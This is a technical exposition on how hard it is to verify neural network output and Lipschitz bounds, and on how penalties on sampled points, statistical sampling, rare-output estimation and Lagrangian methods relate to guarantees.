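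Verification, the general task of proving that outputs stay in a permitted set for all inputs in a given set, is hard for the same reasons. Froese and colleagues credit this result to several works, including *Reluplex* (2022) by Katz, Barrett and colleagues. Anyone can prove that a limit fails by giving an input that breaks it, which can be checked by running the network once. For a limit that holds, no comparably short proof exists in general, unless another widely believed conjecture, NP ≠ coNP, is false.

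### Networks with few inputs

The reductions so far use one input per variable or link, so networks with few inputs might still be easier to bound exactly. Many controllers have only a few inputs, and researchers often assume that images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels.

For a fixed number of inputs d and a fixed number of layers, the listing procedure runs in polynomial time, but d appears in the exponent. With ten inputs and one hidden layer of n = 1,000 units, it takes about 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ steps. A method that took 2ᵈ·n² steps would need only about a billion. Such a method is called fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that its running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's size.

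W[1]-hardness is evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for the clique problem, which asks whether a graph of n nodes contains k nodes that are all linked to one another. Trying every group of k nodes takes about nᵏ steps, and most researchers believe that no algorithm can avoid having k in the exponent of n.

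Froese and colleagues prove W[1]-hardness for networks with a single hidden layer. They start from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Their network has one input per colour. They assign each node a whole number so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. For each colour, the network has a function of that colour's input, with a narrow spike of height 1 at each number assigned to a node of that colour. For each pair of colours, it has a function of the sum of the two inputs, with a spike wherever that sum belongs to two linked nodes. The network's output is the sum of all these functions.

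With three colours there are six functions, each at most 1, so the output is at most 6. Suppose the nodes 1, 2 and 4 have different colours and are all linked. At the input (1, 2, 4), the three colour functions equal 1, and so do the three pair functions, which are evaluated at the sums 3, 5 and 6, so the output is 6. If the graph contains no such triangle, then at every input at least one function is zero, and the output never exceeds 5. The number of input coordinates equals the size of the clique, however large the graph is, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for the maximum would also give one for finding cliques.

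Froese and colleagues use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to determine how much time the problem needs. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with m variables grows exponentially in m. An algorithm taking 2^√m steps would refute it, while one taking 1.3ᵐ steps would not. The hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP and likewise unproven. If it holds, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and listing all the pieces is close to the best possible method. A better algorithm might still reduce the exponent by a constant factor. For a network with d inputs and n units, it is not known whether an algorithm could run in n^(d/2) steps instead of nᵈ. With ten inputs and 1,000 units, that would reduce the number of steps from 10³⁰ to 10¹⁵.

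Computing the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is hard in the same way. However, the spikes in these constructions require negative output weights, because each spike has to come down again. A sum of ReLUs with positive weights is convex, so it has no separate valleys, and following the slope downhill leads to its minimum. This raised hope that networks with positive output weights would be easier to certify.

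Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is also W[1]-hard for convex networks. Convexity helps with finding a minimum, but the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over slopes. Their reduction turns a search for a small pattern of linked nodes in a larger graph into the problem of finding the longest subset sum. Each choice in the search has its own two coordinates, where the possible sums fill a polygon whose corners lie on a circle. The longest sum must end at a corner, and each corner represents a candidate, with the opposite corner as its mirror image. Further coordinates compare the choices, and the sum reaches its full length only if the choices agree. A pattern of k nodes requires 11k + 1 inputs, and no hidden unit needs more than nine non-zero weights.

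### One input and many layers

Depth can make the problem hard even with a single input. In the construction of Li and colleagues, n folds divide [0, 1] into 2ⁿ short intervals, one for each way to set n true/false variables. Further layers combine the folded signals so that the slope on each interval is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of clauses that its setting makes true. The Lipschitz constant therefore gives the largest number of clauses that any setting can satisfy, which is NP-hard to approximate to within a factor below 22/21. Froese and colleagues prove that, for a single input and unlimited depth, approximating either the maximum or the Lipschitz constant to within any factor is NP-hard. The first layers of their network extract the digits of the input one after another.

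These results depend on inputs with many digits. A single 32-bit input can take at most about 4.3 billion values, and a computer can run a small network on each one. The problem becomes hard again with longer numbers or several inputs.

### How close an estimate can come

Jordan and Dimakis proved one of the first limits on approximating the Lipschitz constant. Their result applies when input changes are measured in the sum norm or the maximum norm. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of N^(1−c) for any c > 0, where N is the size of the network's description. When N is a million, N^0.9 is about 250,000. The proof shows that estimating the Lipschitz constant is at least as hard as estimating the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph with no links between them. That problem is among the hardest to approximate.

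Froese and colleagues show that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, the Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate to within any factor, however large. They start with the problem of deciding whether a network's output is ever positive, and pass that output through one more ReLU. If the output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Any estimate correct to within a factor must then also be 0, so computing one would settle whether the original output is ever positive. The argument also works without constant networks, since adding a very slight slope to the output leaves almost the same gap between the two cases.

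Suppose a polynomial-time method were sound, meaning it always returned a valid upper bound, and never overshot by more than a factor of 1,000. It would be an approximation algorithm of the kind that these theorems rule out unless P = NP. Unless P = NP, then, every sound polynomial-time method overshoots by more than a factor of 1,000 on some networks, and the same holds for any other factor. The theorems do not show which methods are loose on the networks that people train, so that has to be measured.

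For one hidden layer with positive output weights, the bound can be approximated well when there are few inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana describe a simple method that uses a set of directions spread evenly around the origin. For each direction u, the method adds up the vectors a with a·u > 0, and it keeps the longest sum found. If u lies within an angle θ of the true longest sum, the sum for u is at least cos θ times as long as the true longest sum.

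On the example network, eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart are enough for a useful bound. The direction (0, 1) selects the second and third vectors, which sum to (−1, 2), with length 2.24. One of the eight directions lies within 22.5 degrees of the longest sum, so the true constant is at most 2.24/cos 22.5° ≈ 2.42. This shows that the network respects the sensitivity limit of 2.5, which the product bound of 3 could not show.

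The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and higher accuracy makes the growth steeper. Froese and colleagues report an improved method by Cao, Qi and Wang whose running time contains the factor (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) for a relative error of ε. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% multiplies this factor by 100 with five inputs and by about 32,000 with ten. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that no deterministic algorithm can keep the number of inputs out of the exponent of 1/ε unless every W[1] problem is fixed-parameter tractable.

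### Networks that escape the worst case

These theorems show that no fast algorithm computes the exact bound for every network, but the bound may still be easy to compute for a particular network, as it is for the example network. The hard cases are networks that researchers built to encode graphs and formulas, and training on ordinary data may never produce similar ones.

Nobody has yet found a convincing description of what would make the exact bound easier to compute for trained networks. Small or sparse weights are not enough, because the one-hidden-layer constructions of Froese and colleagues already use weights of moderate size and only a few non-zero weights per unit. A small number of pieces would help, but Froese and colleagues doubt that any natural assumption guarantees this, and they do not know whether real networks would satisfy such an assumption. In practice, Jordan and Dimakis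 note that their exact solver usually takes much less time than its exponential worst case, but they consider it unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers.

Some restricted families of networks have guaranteed fast algorithms. If all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, the network is convex at any depth. Froese and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant can then be computed in polynomial time when input changes are measured in the sum norm, by solving one linear program for each input and sign. For the maximum norm, the method needs 2ᵈ linear programs for d inputs, which is practical for ten inputs but not for a hundred. However, networks in this family can represent only convex functions. As an alternative, Froese and colleagues suggest making fast verification a goal of training.

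## What does a penalty on a finite set of points guarantee?

During training, a developer needs to know at every step how badly the network breaks its limit, and no fast algorithm computes the exact answer. A cheap substitute is to check a limited number of points and penalise any violations there. Training then minimises

task loss + λ · [v(z₁) + v(z₂) + … + v(zₘ)]/m,

where z₁, …, zₘ are the points, v(z) measures how far the network exceeds the limit at z, and the penalty weight λ sets how much violations count against the task loss. For an output bound B, v(z) can be max(0, ‖f(z)‖ − B)². For a sensitivity limit, the length of the gradient at z takes the place of ‖f(z)‖. The method works with almost any architecture and adds only a few evaluations of the network to each training step.

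Suppose the limit for the example network is 2 and the penalty is computed at the corners (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The outputs there are 2, 1 and 0, so the penalty is zero, even though the output at the fourth corner, (−1, 1), is 3. A small change in the weights can raise the penalty but not lower it, so training has nothing to correct at these points. A larger λ makes no difference, because it multiplies zero.

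More points would help, but the average violation can be small even when the largest violation is large. The example network's output exceeds 2 on one sixteenth of the square, by as much as 1 at the corner, but the excess averaged over the whole square is 1/48, or about 0.02.

### Random points and the average output

The simplest choice is to draw the points at random. *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, the source of the 3-SAT reduction above, penalises the mean squared output at m random points. This mean estimates the square of a weighted function norm, which is the root mean square of the output under a chosen distribution of inputs. The estimate's error shrinks as 1/√m. For the example network and uniformly distributed inputs, the norm is √(7/6) ≈ 1.08, about a third of the maximum.

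The result depends on where the points come from, and Rannen Triki and colleagues tried three sources. Unlabelled data that the network doesn't train on have the same distribution as the real inputs, but the supply is limited. A Gaussian distribution with a mean and variance based on the training data gives unlimited points, but they look like noise instead of images. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data, gives unlimited and more realistic points. But it tends to leave out some kinds of example, so the researchers widened the distribution it samples from.

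With only 100 handwritten digits for training, the penalty improved test accuracy more than dropout or batch normalisation, two standard remedies for overfitting. Computing the penalty at Gaussian points centred at 5 or 10 made training diverge. A second test used a network that labels the parts of street scenes. Cutting its training set from 2,975 images to 500 lowered its score from 60.8% to 47.2%, and the penalty, computed on other, unlabelled images, recovered some of the loss. These experiments measured accuracy, which a penalty can improve without bounding the network's largest output.

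A bound on the average implies only a weak bound on each point in the batch. If the mean squared output over m points is at most A, a single point could account for the whole sum, so its squared output can be as large as mA. With 64 points and A = 1, one output could be as large as 8. To extend this bound to all inputs that the distribution can produce, Rannen Triki and colleagues have to assume that every possible batch satisfies the bound on the average. Drawing a new batch at each step brings training closer to that assumption but cannot verify it.

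### Points between real and generated data

The best-known penalty on sensitivity comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has a generator, which produces artificial examples such as images, and a second network that compares them with real ones. In the Wasserstein version, the second network, called the critic, gives each example a score, and training the critic widens the gap between its average scores for real and generated examples. If the critic's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the generated examples would have to move to match the real ones.

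*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which all real data points are at 0 and all generated ones are at 10. The critic f(x) = −x produces a gap of 10, and no critic with a slope of at most 1 can produce a larger one. Without that limit, −100x would produce a gap of 1,000, and the gap would no longer measure distance.

The original method kept every weight of the critic within a fixed interval, which often left the critic too simple. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced this with a gradient penalty,

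λ · average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖₂ − 1)²,

where each x̂ is a random point on the line between a real example and a generated one. They used λ = 10 throughout. They chose these lines because an optimal critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that join each generated example to its real counterpart. The penalty therefore discourages slopes below 1 as well as above it. Gulrajani and colleagues considered it intractable to enforce the condition everywhere, and justified their choice of points by the good results.

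Each of 200 randomly chosen architectures was trained on small images twice, once with the standard GAN objective and once with the new method. At a moderate threshold for image quality, the new method alone succeeded on 147 architectures, both succeeded on 42 and neither on 11.

However, a penalty can make training more stable without enforcing the limit. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Mitliagkas (2019), in *Gradient Penalty from a Maximum Margin Perspective*, point out that a Lipschitz limit must hold for the slope at every point, and a soft penalty on interpolated points does not ensure this. They suggest instead that the method works because the penalty pushes the boundary between two classes away from the data. In a small two-class experiment, gradient penalties generally made the average distance to the boundary two to three times as large. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*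 (2018) objects that the penalty leaves large parts of the domain unexamined, and that the generated examples may be far from the real data early in training.

Suppose the example network's real input is (1, 1) and its generated input is (1, −1). Every point interpolated between them lies on the right-hand edge of the square, where the slope is 1 or √2. A penalty on slopes above 1.5 is therefore zero, although the slope reaches √5 ≈ 2.24 in the upper left quarter.

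A GAN may not need the limit to hold for every input. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs*, prove that the critic's limit only has to hold in the region between real and generated examples. Even there, they note, the penalty usually leaves the Lipschitz constant above 1. They also object to penalising every sampled slope above 1, because the Lipschitz constant depends only on the largest slope and the extra penalties distort the critic. Penalising only the largest slope in each batch gave a better critic in small tests, but almost the same image quality on a standard set of photographs.

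### Searching for the worst points

Developers can also search for violations directly instead of relying on random sampling. A common method is gradient ascent, which moves a point in small steps in the direction that raises the output fastest while keeping it inside the domain. On the example network, the result depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Share of the square | Output where the search stops |
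|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0 < x₂, or x₁ < x₂ < 0 | 3/8 | 3 |
| x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0 | 1/4 | 2 |
| x₂ < 0 < x₁ | 1/4 | 1 |
| x₂ < x₁ < 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

A random point violates the limit of 2 with probability 1/16, while a search started from a random point finds a violation with probability 3/8. Ten random points all miss the violation 52% of the time, and ten searches all miss it 0.9% of the time. A search that fails ends at a point where no small step raises the output, so its failure does not prove that the limit holds.

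Adversarial training relies on a search for inputs that make the network fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, cite evidence that the resulting protection transfers poorly to other search methods, so the network can still fail on inputs that a different search finds.

Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, applies the idea to sensitivity. Earlier attempts to penalise the ratio ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖ at random pairs had worked badly on anything but toy data, according to Terjék because the ratio at a random pair is usually far below the maximum. Terjék's method starts at an input x with a random direction and uses one gradient computation to find a direction in which the output changes faster. It then moves a random distance in that direction to get y, and penalises the pair if the ratio exceeds the target.

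On small photographs, training the critic with this penalty led to better images than training it with the gradient penalty, with an average FID of 13.0 against 18.9. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On large portraits, the gradient penalty did better, with 8.7 against 14.7. In the experiment on small photographs, the target for the Lipschitz constant was 1, but the critic's slopes settled near 5, so the penalty restrained the critic but did not enforce the limit.

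Terjék recommends adjusting the settings according to how many violations the search finds in each batch. A low count can mean either that the penalty is strong or that the search has become too weak to find the remaining violations.

*CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) keeps a set of input pairs and updates it throughout training. (The name is short for Cheap Lipschitz Training, and the method is unrelated to the image-and-text model CLIP.) Before each update of the network's weights, it moves both points of every pair by gradient ascent on the ratio of output change to input distance. The penalty is the largest ratio in the set rather than the average, so one large ratio counts in full even when the others are small. CLIP also adjusts the penalty coefficient λ during training to keep accuracy on the training data near a target.

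The next table compares networks trained with a target of 90%. The weight penalty discourages large weights. Noise means random changes to every pixel, and the attack searches for a damaging change of Euclidean length at most 2.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on test images | With noise | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 89.8% | 71.8% | 25.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Weight penalty | 89.7% | 71.9% | 24.8% |
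| Handwritten digits | CLIP | 91.6% | 78.0% | 36.2% |
| Clothing | Standard | 92.0% | 25.7% | 1.9% |
| Clothing | Weight penalty | 89.6% | 28.1% | 6.0% |
| Clothing | CLIP | 88.9% | 23.3% | 13.0% |

CLIP helped most against the attack, but on clothing it was less accurate than standard training under random noise. The accuracy under attack is an upper estimate, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. Bungert and colleagues prove several results about training with the exact Lipschitz constant, but the algorithm uses a finite set of pairs, and they leave guarantees for it to future work. The algorithm's search can also get stuck. If both points of a pair lie in the piece x₂ < x₁ < 0 of the example network, the ratio is zero and stays zero after any small move, so the pair never reaches the steep quarter.

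### What fresh random points establish

If points are drawn at random after the network is finished, they can be used to bound the probability p that a random input violates the limit. The chance that n independent points show no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% if p is larger than about 3/n, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. A tester who finds no violation in n points can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. This bound is 1% for three hundred points and one in a million for three million. The coverage rule of Marzari and colleagues uses the same calculation, and it also doesn't bound the size of any violations.

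In high dimensions, almost any number of random points can miss a small region. A cube of side 0.1 inside [−1, 1]²⁰ fills a fraction (0.1/2)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶ of the domain. At a billion random points per second, it would take about three billion years on average to hit the cube once.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that supplied the points. Suppose a tester draws a million points from the right half of the example network's square. The output exceeds 2 at none of them, and the tester correctly concludes that violations are rarer than three in a million there. But in the left half, one point in eight is a violation. If a new distribution makes no set of inputs more than K times as likely as the old one did, the bound rises to at most 3K/n. No such K exists for a distribution that gives the left half positive probability, because the old one gave it probability zero.

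Estimating how often violations occur takes many more samples than finding one. If the probability p of a violation is one in a million, three million points give a 95% chance of finding one, but estimating p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100 million. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) makes the same distinction for the probability that a language model reproduces part of its training text almost word for word, where a reliable estimate also takes orders of magnitude more samples than a single hit.

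### Points that training has already used

The 3/n rule does not apply to the points in the penalty, because training has adjusted the network to satisfy the limit at those points. A sufficiently flexible network could satisfy the limit at all of them and violate it almost everywhere else.

A valid bound has to account for all the networks that training could have produced. If there are K possible networks, the chance that at least one with violation probability above p passes all n points is at most K(1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, every network that passes therefore has a violation probability of at most about

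(ln K + 3)/n.

A network with 1,000 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln K is about 22,000. A 1% bound then requires about 2.2 million points instead of 300. The formula overestimates the number of points needed, since training could never reach most of these settings, but it holds for any training method.

The scenario approach, developed in control engineering, gives a sharper result for convex optimisation problems. Suppose the solution has d adjustable numbers and satisfies n randomly drawn constraints. The chance that it violates more than a fraction ε of all constraints is at most the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 1, this matches the rule for fresh points. For d = 10, about 1,600 randomly drawn constraints give 95% confidence that the solution violates at most 1% of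 all constraints. Training a neural network's weights is generally not a convex problem, so the result does not apply to it directly.

The theory of constrained learning covers limits on averages. It typically bounds the true average violation by the average violation on the n training points, plus a term that grows with the variety of functions the network can represent and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Rannen Triki and colleagues prove a bound on the task loss that also grows with the mismatch between the real inputs and the points used for the penalty.

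The easiest solution is to keep some points out of training and test the finished network on them once. If a developer instead tests 100 saved versions on the same points and picks one that passes, then K = 100 and the bound rises from 3/n to about 7.6/n.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Some outputs are so harmful that producing them on even one in a billion inputs is too often, and measuring such a rate by random testing takes too much computation. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in language models with one, two and four layers. These models read a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and score every possible next token. The task was to estimate how often a particular token gets the highest score on inputs from a specified distribution. The true probabilities, measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method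 could run the model only 65,536 times.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more likely, then weights each input to correct for the change. On the example network, outputs above 2.6 occur on 1% of the square, all of it in the upper left quarter. If we draw all the points from that quarter, 4% of them produce outputs above 2.6, and each gets a weight of 1/4. The estimate is still correct on average, and it is based on four times as many of these rare outputs. For language models, Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score.

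An alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need an input that produces the rare output. It records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns n records into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 records yield more than four billion.

Importance sampling gave better estimates, but it depends on a successful search. Wu and Hilton's counterexample is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

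In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the search-based methods often return zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Activation extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu propose multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. On the example network, the output exceeds 2 on 6.25% of the square, and it exceeds 2.6 on 16% of that region. Multiplying the two gives 1%, and each factor is easier to estimate than the product. Their method fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values, then applies splitting to those values. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally in the score, the method came first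 on two of the three models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation came first because it mostly overestimated. Extrapolation is therefore the more cautious choice for a safety check, but it isn't guaranteed to overestimate on a new model.

Two other approaches avoid sampling the rare event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores test queries by how likely each is to produce the unwanted behaviour, fits a straight line to the ten highest scores on a suitable scale, and extends it to the number of queries expected in use. Because the fit uses only ten scores, the forecast is sensitive to which queries are in the test. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates approximate statistics of each layer's values from the weights, without running the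 network on any input. This method needs much less computation than random sampling for the same accuracy, but it covers only wide networks with random, untrained weights.

Training could also use an estimate of the probability of a bad output as the penalty. Wu and Hilton note that with importance sampling this is essentially adversarial training, because only inputs that produce the bad output contribute to the estimate. An estimate based on the network's internal values could penalise a bad output even if nobody has found an input that produces it. However, any of these estimates may be too low.

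### From points to a proof

A finite set of points can prove a bound over all inputs if the developer also knows how fast the output can change. Suppose every input in the domain lies within distance h of one of the points, and L is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The output at any input then differs from the output at the nearest point by at most L·h, so

true maximum ≤ largest output at the points + L·h.

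With a single point at the centre of the domain, this covering argument reduces to the bound f(c) + L·R from the first section, which is 3.16 for the example network. The three corners that satisfied the limit of 2 give a looser bound of 2 + 2√5 ≈ 6.47, because the fourth corner is at distance 2 from the nearest of them.

A grid that divides the square into equal cells, with a point at the centre of each, does better. For h = 0.1, the cells can have sides of about 0.14, which takes about 200 points. Rounding up to 15 cells per side gives 225 points and h ≈ 0.094. The largest output at these points is 2.8, so the true maximum is at most 2.8 + √5 · 0.094 ≈ 3.01. This certifies every limit above 3.01 for all inputs in the square.

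L has to be an upper bound, because a value from a search over pairs, as in CLIP, may be too low, and the result would then be only another estimate. A loose upper bound still works. With the product bound of 3 instead of √5, the same grid proves that the maximum is at most 3.08.

The same argument cannot bound the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network from sampled slopes. It requires a limit on how fast the slope changes, but the slope of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. A slope sampled on one linear piece therefore does not bound the slope on the next one, however close it is.

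The number of points is the main obstacle. In d dimensions, a grid on [−1, 1]ᵈ needs about (√d/h)ᵈ points. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, so for h = 0.1 the grid needs 280⁷⁸⁴ points, or roughly 10¹⁹¹⁸. A better arrangement would not make this feasible, because each point covers only a ball of radius 0.1, and covering the cube takes at least 10¹⁶⁷³ such balls.

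## How does the weight of a penalty change the guarantee?

A larger penalty weight λ makes the same violation add more to the loss, so training should leave smaller violations. Comparing the trained network with one that respects the limit gives an upper bound on their size.

Write ℓ(θ) for the task loss and V(θ) for the measured violation, which is zero if the network respects the limit at every chosen point. Suppose training finds the weights θ_λ with the lowest possible total, ℓ + λV. Let ℓ_F be the lowest loss of any network with V = 0, and ℓ₀ the lowest loss without any limit. The network that achieves ℓ_F pays no penalty, so its total is ℓ_F, and the total at θ_λ cannot be higher:

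ℓ(θ_λ) + λ·V(θ_λ) ≤ ℓ_F.

Since ℓ(θ_λ) is at least ℓ₀, it follows that

V(θ_λ) ≤ (ℓ_F − ℓ₀)/λ.

*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, derives this inequality for squared violations.

A developer rarely knows ℓ_F or ℓ₀ before training, but rough bounds on them are enough. A network that outputs zero for every input satisfies every output bound and every sensitivity limit. A ten-class classifier of this kind gives each class a probability of 10%, so its cross-entropy loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Since the loss is never negative, V is at most 2.30/λ, and λ = 230 guarantees a measured violation of at most 0.01.

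This guarantee covers only the quantity in the penalty, and if that is an average, a single point can account for all of it. Suppose the developer wants each of 10,000 points to exceed the limit by at most 0.1. The inequality requires λ = 230,000 if V is the average excess, 2.3 million if V is the average squared excess, and 23 if V is the largest excess. None of these weights guarantees anything about inputs outside those 10,000 points.

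The inequality also assumes that training finds the global minimum. If the total is only within δ of its minimum, the inequality holds with δ added to the numerator, but δ is usually unknown for a trained network. The textbook chapter proves that a method that only finds points where the total's gradient is nearly zero can converge to a solution that violates the limit.

### One weight and one limit

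Take a network with a single weight, f(x) = θx on the interval [0, 1], and one training example, with output 3 at x = 1. If the output must not exceed 2, the problem is to minimise (θ − 3)² subject to θ ≤ 2. The solution is θ = 2, with a loss of 1.

With a squared penalty, the total (θ − 3)² + λ·max(0, θ − 2)² is lowest at θ = 2 + 1/(1 + λ). With an absolute-value penalty, λ·max(0, θ − 2), the minimum is at θ = 3 − λ/2 when λ is below 2, and at θ = 2 when λ is 2 or more.

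| λ | Violation with squared penalty | Limit on it from the inequality | Violation with absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |

The squared penalty never removes the violation, because its slope is zero at the limit θ = 2, where the loss is still falling with a slope of 2. A small step past the limit therefore always lowers the total. The absolute-value penalty has slope λ as soon as θ passes 2, so λ = 2 is enough to cancel the slope of the loss.

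### Exact penalties and Lagrange multipliers

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the solution of the constrained problem. The required weight depends on the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable loss falls as the limit rises. In the example, raising the limit from 2 to 2.01 lowers the best loss from 1 to about 0.98, so the multiplier is 2. According to the textbook chapter, when there are several limits, the constrained solution is a local minimum of the absolute-value total whenever the weight on each violation exceeds the largest multiplier. If the penalty averages over m points, each violation has weight λ/m, so λ must exceed m times the largest multiplier.

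The kink that makes the penalty exact also makes it harder to minimise. With λ = 10 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the example never converges. The slope just above the limit is 8, so a step from there moves θ down to about 1.2, and θ then climbs until it passes 2 again.

A fixed penalty can fail to give the solution of a constrained problem, whatever its weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.6. The solution has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. They prove that adding a fixed multiple of sin x to the objective never gives this solution, because the sum curves downwards across the whole interval and so has its minimum at one end. A weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit,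 and a weight above 1 gives x = 0, where cos x is 1 instead of 0.8.

They criticize penalties on the quantity itself but exempt penalties on violations. Adding λ·max(0, sin x − 0.6) can work, but only if λ is large enough. The constrained solution is a local minimum for any λ above the multiplier, 0.75, and the global minimum only when λ exceeds 2. Even at λ = 3, gradient descent from any angle above 72 degrees moves to x = π/2 and stays there, with a violation of 0.4.

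### Adjusting the weight during training

Since nobody knows the multipliers in advance, a program can learn them. The Lagrangian method gives each limit its own multiplier μ and repeats the update

μ ← max(0, μ + η·(measured value − limit)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier grows while the network exceeds the limit and shrinks when there is room to spare. In the one-weight example, minimising (θ − 3)² + μ(θ − 2) gives θ = 3 − μ/2. Starting from μ = 0 with η = 1, θ takes the values 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, and approaches 2 as μ approaches 2.

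The augmented Lagrangian method keeps a squared penalty as well and minimises

(θ − 3)² + μ(θ − 2) + λ(θ − 2)².

After each minimisation, it adds 2λ times the remaining violation to μ. With λ fixed at 9, the violation is 0.1 after the first round, 0.01 after the second and 0.001 after the third. The squared penalty alone would need λ = 999 to reach 0.001. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.252 Nonlinear Programming*, the method's main advantages are that the weight has to exceed some threshold but doesn't have to grow without limit, and that convergence is faster.

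Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and learned weights on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. The Lagrangian method, which learns the weight as a multiplier, reached 70% in 15 of 20 runs when they used the same values as its step sizes. Its accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable fixed weight, but each trial is a full training run. The multiplier updates added about 5% to the running time.

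The method can also oscillate. Plain updates do not converge on the cosine problem, so Ramirez and colleagues had to damp them, which adds another setting to tune.

Multipliers can remove violations at the chosen points, but an input outside the set has no multiplier and adds nothing to the total. Zhou and colleagues applied the augmented Lagrangian to the largest slope of a GAN critic among the points sampled in each batch. The measured slope quickly reached the target of 1 and stayed there, whereas it kept changing under ordinary gradient penalties. The slope was also measured only at sampled points, so the result does not show that the critic's Lipschitz constant was 1.

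A multiplier can enforce a limit over all inputs if the measured quantity is a sound bound. Kuang and colleagues use the product bound K̂, which holds over the whole input space. They minimise loss + μ·K̂ and periodically multiply μ by K̂/L*, where L* is the limit. K̂ moves back and forth across the limit during training, so they report results only from steps at which K̂ is at most L*. A network saved at such a step has a valid guarantee even if training never found a minimum.

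ReLU networks were trained on handwritten digits with ten limits between 10 and 100. The training loss was 0.0033 at the strictest limit and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at the loosest. Test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% across all limits and methods compared, so the stricter limits did little harm to accuracy on this easy task.

Penalising the product bound can also make it tighter. Two linear layers with the matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(0.1, 1) together leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product bound is 10. Training can lower the bound to 1 without changing the function, by making both matrices the identity. Kuang and colleagues argue that large networks allow many such changes. They prove that, for linear networks that compute the identity, minimising the product bound makes it equal to the true constant.

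### From a weight near zero to a very large one

CLIP, the method that keeps a set of input pairs with large slopes, approximates the problem of minimising loss + λ·Lip(f), which penalises the Lipschitz constant however small it already is. Bungert and colleagues prove that as λ rises, the Lipschitz constant of the network that minimises this sum never increases and its training loss never decreases. They also work out the limits as λ approaches zero and infinity, assuming that the network's weights converge.

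As λ tends to zero, the best network approaches the one with the smallest Lipschitz constant among those that fit the training data perfectly, if any exist. A perfect fit with Lipschitz constant K has zero loss, so its loss plus penalty is λK. The best network's total is no higher, so its Lipschitz constant is at most K and its loss is at most λK, which tends to zero with λ. At λ = 0 exactly, all perfect fits have the same total, whatever their Lipschitz constants.

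As λ tends to infinity, the network becomes constant. With a squared loss, its output is the average of the training outputs, or the nearest constant the network can produce.

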